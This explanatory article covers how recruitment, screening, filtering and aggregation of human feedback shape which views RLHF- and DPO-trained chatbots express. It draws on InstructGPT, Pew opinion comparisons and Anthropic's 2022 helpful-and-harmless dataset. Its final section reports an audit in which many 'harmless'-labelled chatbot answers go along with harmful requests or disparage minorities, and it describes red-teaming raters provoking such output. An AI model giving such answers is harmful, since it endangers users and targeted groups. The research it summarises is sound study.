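# How the selection and filtering of human feedback shapes whose views a chatbot represents

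## How ratings become chatbot behaviour

Human feedback consists of the ratings, rankings, written answers and button clicks that developers collect from people and use to change how a chatbot responds. It affects the chatbot's tone, how readily it helps with dangerous requests and the views it expresses on contested subjects. Researchers call the people who judge the answers labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, and "rater" covers all three.

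Chatbot developers decide who rates answers, which answers the raters see, which ratings to discard and what to do when raters disagree. Together these decisions make up the curation of feedback, and filtering is the part that discards content, individual ratings or whole raters. People disagree about how heavily to filter for safety, since light filtering lets through careless and malicious ratings, while heavy filtering can remove raters merely for holding unusual opinions. They also disagree about how far the make-up of rater and engineering teams explains a model's blind spots, the kinds of error or omission that the people who built or rated it did not notice. Both disputes depend on how individual ratings turn into chatbot behaviour.

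### From text prediction to preference data

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that continues text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on a very large body of writing until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The resulting model writes fluently on almost any subject, but Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that it tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased ones. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be aware of but should not assert in half of its replies on the subject.

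Developers therefore train the model a second time, on a much smaller collection of good answers to requests. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, makes the model answer a question instead of continuing it.

Human preferences usually come in after that. The developer gives the fine-tuned model a prompt, draws two or more responses from it, and asks a rater which is better. The records of these choices are the preference data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as machine learning. The method is appealing in practice because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the book's chapter *Preference Data*.

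Many rating forms let raters say how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce the scale to a binary choice before training on it. A rater who found one answer slightly clumsy then counts as much as one who found it insulting. Lambert also warns that the "chosen" answer was only preferred to the alternative shown, and both may have been wrong.

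### The reward model, RLHF and DPO

Raters can judge only a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot will ever give. To cover the rest, developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts raters' approval. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

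Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it has seen. They subtract a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned starting model, so that training maximises

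average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for the answers the new model gives, it averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the starting model. This problem has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(score/β).

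Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization (DPO) from that solution. The scores determine the ideal model, and the ideal model also determines the scores, up to a constant. That constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference data, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Where the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, RLHF and DPO have the same ideal result, so the arithmetic that follows applies to both.

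### How an answer that 30% of raters wanted disappears

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the example of a request for a drink. Suppose one candidate response recommends coffee, the other recommends tea, and 70% of raters prefer coffee. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between them is ln(0.7/0.3), or ln(7/3), which is about 0.85. If the starting model recommends each drink equally often, then after ideal training the odds of coffee over tea are exp(0.85/β), or (7/3)^(1/β).

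| Penalty strength β | Odds of A over B after training | Share of B among the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 49 to 9 | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | about 4,784 to 1 | 0.02% |

At a penalty strength of 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. At 0.1, it recommends tea about once in 4,800 times. Tea nearly disappears because training maximises an average score, not because raters strongly disliked tea or because of an error in the reward model, which still predicts that 30% of raters would choose it. Going from half coffee to all coffee raises the average score by about 0.42. At a strength of 0.1, the penalty for this change is only 0.07, so the gain outweighs it. At a strength of 1, the penalty would be 0.69, which is more than the gain.

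Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. They also show that training preserves a split between raters poorly when the starting model already favours one answer. If β stays at 1 but the starting model recommends tea nine times in ten, the trained model recommends coffee only about one time in five, although 70% of raters preferred it. They examined pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model often gave one answer in a pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its word probabilities, which makes long texts less probable than short ones.

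The figure of 4,784 assumes perfect training on a perfect reward model, and real training has neither. Developers can stop training early, which preserves some of the starting model's variety. A real reward model may also understate the gap. If it had learned a gap of 0.085 instead of 0.85, a penalty strength (β) of 0.1 would restore the 70/30 split exactly. Xiao and colleagues accept that β may be a useful correction in such cases. Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that favours varied answers, and its ideal result matches the raters' split. In its pure form it sometimes made the model write gibberish, so they restricted it to answers that the starting model already found plausible. That version reduced the mismatch between chatbot and reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods (2026), still presents collapse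 as the result of maximising the score with no penalty, and reports that it most affects groups with few entries in the preference data.

Majority voting makes matters worse because it discards minority votes before the reward model is trained. If ten raters judge the pair and the developer records only the winner, a seven-to-three vote becomes "A is better". The reward model is then fitted to a 100% preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula reaches only when the gap between the scores is infinite. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that the ideal model then never gives answer B, however strong the penalty. Even the cautious setting of 1, which would have preserved the 70/30 split, no longer helps.

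This can happen without a formal vote. With a single rater per pair, every pair looks unanimous. With three raters and a true split of 70 to 30, all three will choose coffee about a third of the time. In practice, similar prompts soften the effect, because a model trained on many single choices about drinks can learn the overall split from them. Reward models also tend to give scores well short of infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this is why RLHF is less prone to the problem than DPO, which has no separate reward model. The protection is only partial, because a reward model with a score gap of 4 would still make coffee about 55 times as likely as tea at a strength of 1.

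The same authors proposed a different training rule that uses the preference percentages, which cannot exceed 100, instead of scores, which have no upper limit. In the coffee example, at a strength of 0.1, their rule gives odds of about 7 to 1 for the 70/30 split and about 148 to 1 for a unanimous one. Developers can also keep the split in the data by training on a soft label, "70% A", instead of the hard label "A". *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, a position paper (2025), argues that where raters disagree systematically, the full spread of their ratings is a better target than any single label. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, a paper on social choice (2026), notes that soft labels have improved models' predictions in several settings, though richer voting rules often require more information than raters usually supply. However, a soft label keeps the 30% only as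 far as the reward model, and a weak penalty can still remove it afterwards, as the table shows.

Collapse onto the majority answer does harm when the minority was not mistaken. It is not a fault when the question has one correct answer. If 70% of raters pick the correct dose of a medicine, a chatbot should not recommend the wrong one 30% of the time. The preference data alone do not show whether raters were answering a question like this or one on which they could reasonably disagree.

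### Where developers make the choices

Aggregation, the rule that turns several raters' judgments into one training signal, comes late in the process. By then developers have already shaped the result at several earlier points. In rough order:

1. They recruit and screen raters, usually through a specialist vendor. Screening may test skill, or it may test agreement with the developer's own judgments.
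2. They choose the prompts, or decide who writes them. A subject that no prompt raises leaves no trace in the preference data.
3. They generate the candidate responses, preferably from a recent version of the model in training, because preferences about its own habits of writing are more useful than preferences about another model's. If both answers take the same side of an argument, no rater can vote for the other side.
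4. They write the instructions. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" The same rater could answer those two questions differently about the same text.
5. They filter content, discarding prompts, answers or whole batches. Lambert describes contracts of about six weeks, the smaller ones costing around $500,000, in which buyers expect to throw out more of the early deliveries than of the later ones.
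6. They filter raters, removing people who give too many unexpected answers.
7. They aggregate what remains, by majority vote, by averaging, or by feeding in each choice separately. Researchers have compared these rules by experiment.

At some companies, AI systems now supply part of the feedback by applying written rules, so the people who write those rules make choices that human raters would otherwise make.

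Both kinds of filtering depend on a guess about why raters disagree. To test that guess, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had people rejudge a sample of comparisons from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, then looked for the cause of each disagreement. Few disagreements came from outright mistakes. The researchers attributed 37% to different thresholds, where people saw the same flaw but differed on how serious it was, 29% to different criteria and 28% to questions of taste. On these figures, filtering out disagreement as carelessness would mostly remove real differences of opinion.

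The study also found pairs in which both answers were bad. Both contained harmful suggestions in 39% of these pairs, and both were false or irrelevant in 36%. The original raters had to pick one because the form had no option for "both are bad". Replacing the raters would not have helped, since the fault lay in the candidate responses and the form. The study was a close reading of part of one dataset, and it notes that others still need to establish how common these problems are. That will be hard for outsiders because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly released model comes with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

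### Representative raters and a representative model

Developers and critics use "representative" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Representative raters match a stated population on stated traits, such as age, sex, country or political party. A representative model gives answers that reflect the range of views in a stated population. It might vary its answers between conversations or set out several views in a single reply.

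Representative raters do not guarantee a representative model. If the raters in the coffee example were a perfect random sample of a country, the sample would show 30% support for tea, but with a weak penalty tea would still appear in only one answer out of 4,800. If both candidate responses had recommended coffee, tea would have been excluded before anyone rated them. Coyne makes the same point about reward models, which do not necessarily preserve the diversity of the people whose ratings trained them. Conversely, a developer with an unrepresentative pool could make the model more representative than the pool by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, provided that the pool included at least some raters from each group and the developer knew who they were.

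Coyne distinguishes both ideas from diversity. A pool is diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, in whatever proportions. A group that makes up 1% of a country has ten members in a representative pool of a thousand, but a developer who wants to learn about that group's experience of a rare kind of harm may well need more.

### Three roles for a rater

How much this matters depends on the raters' role, which developers seldom state. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment, standing in for a small team that cannot read a hundred thousand answers. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority of their own, like a small legislature, with verdicts that bind the developer because of who the raters are. Each role calls for a different way of curating the feedback.

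| Role | Who should rate | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | By agreement among raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Agreement is the wrong test | Keep the percentages |
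| Authority | A random, representative sample | Agreement is the wrong test | Whatever rule is fair; majority rule is one candidate |

On the extension model, ratings are meant to reproduce the designers' judgment, so raters who resemble the designers do the job better than a cross-section of the public would. Complaints that the raters are unrepresentative therefore don't apply. The designers can overrule any rating they dislike. They also keep full responsibility for the outcome, which Coyne counts in the model's favour. Anyone who objects to the chatbot's views is disagreeing with the designers, and a different pool of raters would not resolve that disagreement.

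The evidence model has two versions. In the first, raters report on a community's standards, such as whether a joke is offensive in a particular country. Proportional representation is the natural method here, for the same reason as in opinion polling. The finding is the percentage of raters who give each answer, and a majority vote discards that information. In the second version, which bears most directly on blind spots, raters report on facts, including whether an answer would hurt someone. Diversity matters more than proportion in this case, because people in a particular situation often notice harms that outsiders miss. A single rater who spots a harm may be right even when nine others don't see it.

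Representation matters most under the authority model. Nobody elected the raters, and users never consented to their decisions, so their only claim to authority is random and representative selection. Majority voting is still easier to justify under this model than one might expect, because people often accept being outvoted as fair when they can hope to win on other questions. The 30% who wanted tea may be in the majority about something else. A group that loses every vote has no such hope, which is one reason Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt majority rule. Coyne suggests that small groups may need more influence than their numbers would give them.

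Coyne advises that designers stop sending every question through one process and instead use their own judgment for the chatbot's tone, evidence for medical doses and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. Using authority is open to dispute because these controversies include whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, and some readers will think that a question with a factual answer should not go to a vote. The advice also leaves open how to weigh the results of different processes when they conflict.

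The argument is stronger about which combinations cannot work. A developer cannot remove raters for disagreeing with its staff and then present the rest as the voice of the public, because that claim depends on the independence that the removal took away. Coyne warns that presenting raters this way can also shift blame for a chatbot's answers onto people who never had the power to decide them.

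## InstructGPT: raters selected for agreement with researchers

InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its raters stood in for OpenAI's researchers, which is roughly what Coyne calls the extension role.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in unusual detail. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. For some 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine responses, and each ranking supplied up to 36 pairs of responses for training the reward model. The training worked by the raters' own judgment, since they preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

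### The screening test

OpenAI found its candidates through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. The researchers assessed them on four criteria:

1. Agreement on sensitive text. The researchers marked a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, counting anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental text. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
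2. Agreement on rankings. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own rankings.
3. Writing. Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Self-assessment. Candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

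The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flagging sensitive text and comparisons, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for writing. They made the final choice by judgment, using anonymised data.

OpenAI wanted a team of raters who could collectively recognise sensitive speech about many groups, but said it could not select them by demographics for legal reasons. It instead asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. This question measures confidence, and a candidate may feel comfortable spotting insults to a group without belonging to it or knowing it well.

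### Who passed

Ouyang and colleagues sent the raters a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire, and 19 replied.

| Trait | Replies |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%, seven other nationalities about 5% each |
| Ethnicity (more than one possible) | Southeast Asian 53%, White 32%, Latinx 16%, Black 11%, East Asian 5% |
| Age | 74% under 35, nobody 65 or over |
| Gender | Male 50%, female 44%, nonbinary or other 6% |
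| Education | Undergraduate degree 53%, master's degree 37%, high school 11% |

So few raters replied that each 5% is one person, and the half of the team that didn't reply may have been different. The researchers describe the raters as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, but the table lists nationality and ethnicity, not residence. The ethnic categories included no South Asian option, so some of the Bangladeshi raters probably chose "Southeast Asian".

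### How agreement carries opinions with it

Screening for agreement can unintentionally select raters who share the researchers' opinions. For example, a test might have 100 comparisons, of which 60 have a clearly better answer and 40 divide thoughtful people. Two equally careful candidates each match the researchers on 54 of the clear cases. On the contested ones, the candidate who shares the researchers' outlook matches them 32 times and the other candidate 16 times. Their totals are 86% and 70%, so a 75% cutoff admits the first and rejects the second purely for having different opinions. The total score can't distinguish the rejected candidate from someone who shares the researchers' outlook but makes more mistakes.

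How much of this happened at OpenAI depends on how many of the test items were contested, and the agreement rates are only indirect evidence. The raters who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To check whether InstructGPT would please people who had not trained it, OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. So the test evidently did not produce a team of like-minded people. It may still have shifted the team's average opinion towards the researchers', which agreement among raters does not measure.

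The published figure for agreement between raters and researchers is the 75% cutoff, which was demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The tasks differed, but candidates apparently had to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones. Ouyang and colleagues also split the screened raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell slightly, from 72.4% for raters in the training groups to 69.6% for the others. These checks make it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of a few individuals. They are weaker evidence about contested opinions, because all five groups had passed the same test and people with quite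 different politics could agree that InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3.

The researchers' influence continued after hiring. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also asked raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning admitting uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. If that explanation is right, different raters given the same instructions might well have trained the model to hedge too.

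Any disagreement that remained after the screening was unlikely to survive training. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons, so most pairs looked unanimous. It also set the penalty strength β at 0.02, a fifth of the lowest value in the coffee-and-tea example. At that strength, ideal training would turn a 70/30 split into odds of more than a billion billion to one. Real training stops far short of that, and OpenAI mixed in some continued pretraining, which limited how far the model drifted.

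Ouyang and colleagues disclosed most of this. They wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to human values in general. They also included OpenAI's customers, who wrote most of the prompts, and noted that the customer waitlist had begun with OpenAI employees. They suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. Because most comparisons had only one rater, this would have required sending such texts to raters from that group.

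### Toxicity labelling in Kenya

Another group of workers shaped ChatGPT by labelling toxic text rather than comparing the chatbot's answers. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation, Perrigo (2023) reported that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya. Around three dozen people labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that could block toxic answers before users saw them. The company confirmed that the workers had contributed to the detector and said their work also helped it remove toxic text from training data.

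The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four he interviewed said the material had scarred them mentally. Sama disputed the figures and said they were 70 passages a shift and $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early.

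This content filtering limits what raters can influence. If the detector blocks a kind of text, raters can't bring it back by preferring it. The boundaries of each category therefore matter, and here too the workers looked to the researchers for guidance. One worker asked OpenAI whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, but the documents Perrigo saw contain no reply.

### Which Americans the models resembled

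A year after InstructGPT, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared the opinions in language models' answers with those of the American public. The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, which had only been pretrained, as far as the researchers could tell. The other five had been trained further on human feedback or examples.

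For each question, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each option, rather than a single reply, and compared this distribution with the distribution of answers in the population and in 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four options, which range from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that puts all its probability on the second option scores 0.67, and one that puts it all on the fourth scores 0.

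The base models matched moderates and people on low incomes best. OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched liberal, well-educated and high-income people best. The scores for an OpenAI base model, davinci, and a later model trained with reinforcement learning, text-davinci-003, show how the order changed:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
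| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model matched every one of these groups less well, but it matched liberals best because its match with them declined least. The1 overall decline occurred mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas real groups are divided even when they lean one way. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Democrats would. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most common answers instead of the full spread, it closely resembled liberals and moderates. We would expect this pattern from a weak penalty, although OpenAI has not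 published the settings it used for this model.

The study is a limited guide to how chatbots behave, because people rarely give them multiple-choice polls, and a model that picks an option when forced to may decline to take sides in conversation. The leaning also varied by topic, and even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on some, such as religion.

### Did the raters cause the shift?

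Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models best matched the views of groups resembling the raters in the InstructGPT questionnaire, who were young and mostly had degrees. They also warned that they could not identify the actual raters from these results, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models.

The evidence for this resemblance is limited to education and age, because the published questionnaire results don't cover politics, income or religion. Only about one respondent in six was American, and nobody knows whether a Filipino or Bangladeshi graduate would answer Pew's questions like an American graduate. The age evidence is also doubtful. No respondent was 65 or over, and the feedback-trained models matched older Americans poorly, but so did the base models, which had no raters.

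The raters also had few chances to express political views. Only about 8% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for opinions, and about 1% asked for a moral judgment. Most of the opinions in its successors' survey answers must have come indirectly, from pretraining or from what the models learned from ratings on other subjects.

AI21's models offer a rough comparison. The feedback-trained version still matched moderates and low-income people best, but it moved slightly in the liberal direction. An earlier AI21 model, j1-grande, had scored 0.025 higher with very conservative people than with very liberal ones, and that lead disappeared in the newer model. The same gap shifted by 0.054 in OpenAI's models, about twice as far. Human feedback therefore does not always produce a shift as large as OpenAI's, but AI21's raters, instructions and training methods may all have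 differed. Differences in pretraining may also account for part of either change, and the vendors had described their models so incompletely that Santurkar and colleagues could not be sure which were purely base models.

The model's outlook may also have come from the researchers. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of how companies collect human feedback, Chalkidis (2025) observes that liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans resemble the owners and skilled employees of large technology companies. If OpenAI's staff fit that description, the screening and instructions could have passed their outlook on to the model, whatever the raters' own backgrounds. An experiment to separate these explanations would need to change the raters and keep the instructions, prompts and starting model the same.

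Reward models show more directly what feedback teaches, because they come before the final stage of training. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models from five teams on 493 of the Pew questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare with people's replies. A second test used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds rated chatbots' answers.

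The match with people's views depended far more on the reward model than on the demographic group. On PRISM, the best reward model scored 0.930 against the views of all participants together, and the worst scored 0.732. Still, the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The order was most consistent for income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.8), and much less consistent for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.3).

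These reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, a different group from the one Santurkar and colleagues had found and closer to the pattern in the earlier base models. If educated raters always pulled a model towards the views of educated liberals, at least some of the seven should have shown it clearly. The similar order across five teams also suggests a common cause rather than the make-up of any one rater pool. That cause could be similar pretraining or shared data, since developers often reuse public preference datasets.

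A model may also score higher with some groups just because those groups are divided. A model that has learned no opinions and spreads its probability evenly over four options would score 1 with a group that splits evenly, but only 0.70 with a group in which 70% choose the first option and the rest divide evenly. Several vague models would therefore all appear to favour the same divided groups. In the earlier study, OpenAI's small base model ada matched every ideological and income group better than the other eight models did, and it is unlikely to have understood them all best.

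Two reward models can rank demographic groups in the same order and still disagree about particular answers, so the shared order doesn't show that they would produce the same chatbot. Elle argues that the order matters because training depends on relative preferences, and models that rank answers alike will therefore train identical chatbots. But even then, the size of the gap between two scores affects how completely training suppresses the lower-scoring answer. The finding better supports a warning about shared blind spots. In a separate test of stereotypes, all seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about certain other groups.

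OpenAI's process likely contributed to the liberal shift in its models, but the evidence does not identify the raters as the cause. The way raters were screened, the instructions they were given and the starting model are all plausible causes.

### What developers have disclosed since

OpenAI's 2022 account of its raters was fuller than those that came later. Chalkidis examined the public documents for six families of models from five companies, up to Claude 4 and GPT-5 in 2025, and looked for answers to ten questions about their use of human feedback, including how each company hired, selected and prepared its raters.

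| Company | Early models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Screening test, instructions and demographics for InstructGPT | Nothing further from GPT-4 onwards |
| Anthropic | Recruitment and demographics in 2022 | A general statement that outside platforms manage its data workers |
| Meta | Tests for people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but no numbers or demographics | Nothing for Llama 3 or 4 |
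| Google | A statement that some Gemini data projects consider diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity | Nothing for later Gemini models or for Gemma |
| Alibaba | Nothing for Qwen | Nothing for Qwen |

Fifty-three percent of InstructGPT's raters gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Chalkidis misreports this as the share based in Southeast Asia.

Chalkidis doubts that secrecy is the main reason for the decline, though he does not rule it out. Companies now focus their reports on reasoning and new abilities, may have changed little in how they collect ratings, and increasingly use feedback from AI systems. In their documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5, the companies do not say whether or how they used human preference data. Chalkidis also criticises companies for omitting outsourced labour from their documents, so that the public has learned about it mainly from journalists,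 as in the Kenyan case.

Contracts are another obstacle, because data vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to publish the data they have bought, according to Lambert. The largest recent public datasets of human preferences belong to the HelpSteer series from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Chalkidis notes that nobody outside the companies that make commercial chatbots can tell how closely such public datasets resemble the ones those companies use. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown. Anyone who suspects that a new chatbot has inherited its raters' opinions would first have to find out how much of its feedback came from people.

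## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset: few raters and light filtering

In 2022 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, released about 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not test whether raters agreed with its researchers. It gave them fairly loose guidance and hoped that variety would make up for mistakes. Other developers have used the data widely. Chalkidis notes, for example, that Meta used them to help train the reward models for Llama 2. Because the data are public, outsiders can also see the answers that raters chose between.

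### Two kinds of conversation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For the helpfulness data, raters asked a chatbot for help with any task that could be done through text. After each message, they saw two candidate responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from that response.

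For the harmless part, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour, which developers call red-teaming. They might ask for help with a bank robbery or try to get the chatbot to use abusive language. At each step they picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that one. Training then treated the other response as the preferred one. A response could therefore count as "harmless" without any rater judging it good, as long as it was less harmful than the alternative.

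The researchers chose this design so that raters could fully exploit the model's weaknesses. They came to think the design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let raters steer conversations in the better direction. The final dataset had about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming.

Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but it gave them some guidance. In the instructions for the helpful part, Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful and that the chatbot should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Researchers also discussed difficult cases with the regular raters in a chat channel. Raters could show how strongly they preferred an answer, and Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

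### Why Anthropic did not filter by agreement

Anthropic tried having raters review each other's conversations and found that agreement between raters was a poor guide to quality. People who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because sophisticated answers are harder to rank. Filtering by agreement would have tended to remove the raters who held the most demanding conversations. The researchers instead spot-checked how well people wrote and how varied their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They banned only a small number of people, for very poor work.

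The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 pairs, and the two matched only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet the choices of the largest reward model trained on these ratings matched the researchers' slightly more often than the raters' did. This is possible because mistakes that vary from rater to rater partly cancel out in training, while the pattern behind their choices remains. The result is good evidence that a developer can tolerate a lot of disagreement in the data.

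Mistakes that raters share do not cancel out. Raters seldom checked facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The reward models had a similar weakness. In a test example that Anthropic's researchers wrote, a chatbot either admits that it can't explain US presidential elections or explains them fluently but gives the wrong number of electors, and the reward models strongly preferred the fluent answer. Bai and colleagues point out that the reward models had been trained only on text written by language models, so an example written by people may have been unusually hard.

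### A crowd of about 20

Bai and colleagues hoped for "the wisdom of the crowd", but when they reviewed their workforce, they found that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole collection, each of them made about 6,500 comparisons on average. Each person's habits would then affect thousands of comparisons, with few other people to balance them.

Most of the raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where Anthropic invited only US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification. Anthropic had tried a general and international pool, but the work looked considerably worse in spot checks, though the researchers did not study this systematically. Selecting for quality therefore excluded workers outside the United States, and some of the apparent difference in quality may have come from judging people by their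 written English.

Anthropic later settled on about 30 "select" raters, half of them from Upwork, who regularly received the high-priority tasks. A wider pool mainly did red-teaming. Both groups received an anonymous survey, which 143 people answered.

| Trait | Wider pool (115 replies) | Select raters (28 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 68% |
| Black | 9% | 4% |
| Asian | 3% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 1% | 4% |
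| Female | 52% | 46% |
| Under 45 | 59% | 89% |
| 55 or over | 16% | 0% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |

Each 4% in the right-hand column is one person, so one of the select raters who replied was Black and one was Hispanic. The published results don't cover politics, religion or income. They also count people rather than comparisons. Because a few raters did so much of the work, the person who made a typical comparison may not resemble the typical respondent.

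Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, according to Chalkidis, so the preferences of those websites' users also had some influence on the model, alongside those of the raters.

### What the "harmless" answers contained

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset from outside in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They first sorted the red-teaming prompts by computer into ten topics, including racist language, theft, drugs, privacy and violence. One topic consisted of prompts that didn't attack anything, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Raters had been left to decide for themselves what counted as harm, so some asked about violent crimes and others asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup. The data have no severity labels, so training gives both kinds of prompt the same weight.

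The auditors then read the answers labeled as preferred in the dataset. They developed three categories from 400 conversations and applied them to a random sample of 4,200, a tenth of the harmless part.

| Category | What the preferred answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains what is wrong with the request | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstands, repeats the question or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
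| Harmful | Goes along with the request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

A program trained on these labels gave a similar distribution across the rest of the harmless part, but it correctly labelled only 52% of the acceptable answers.

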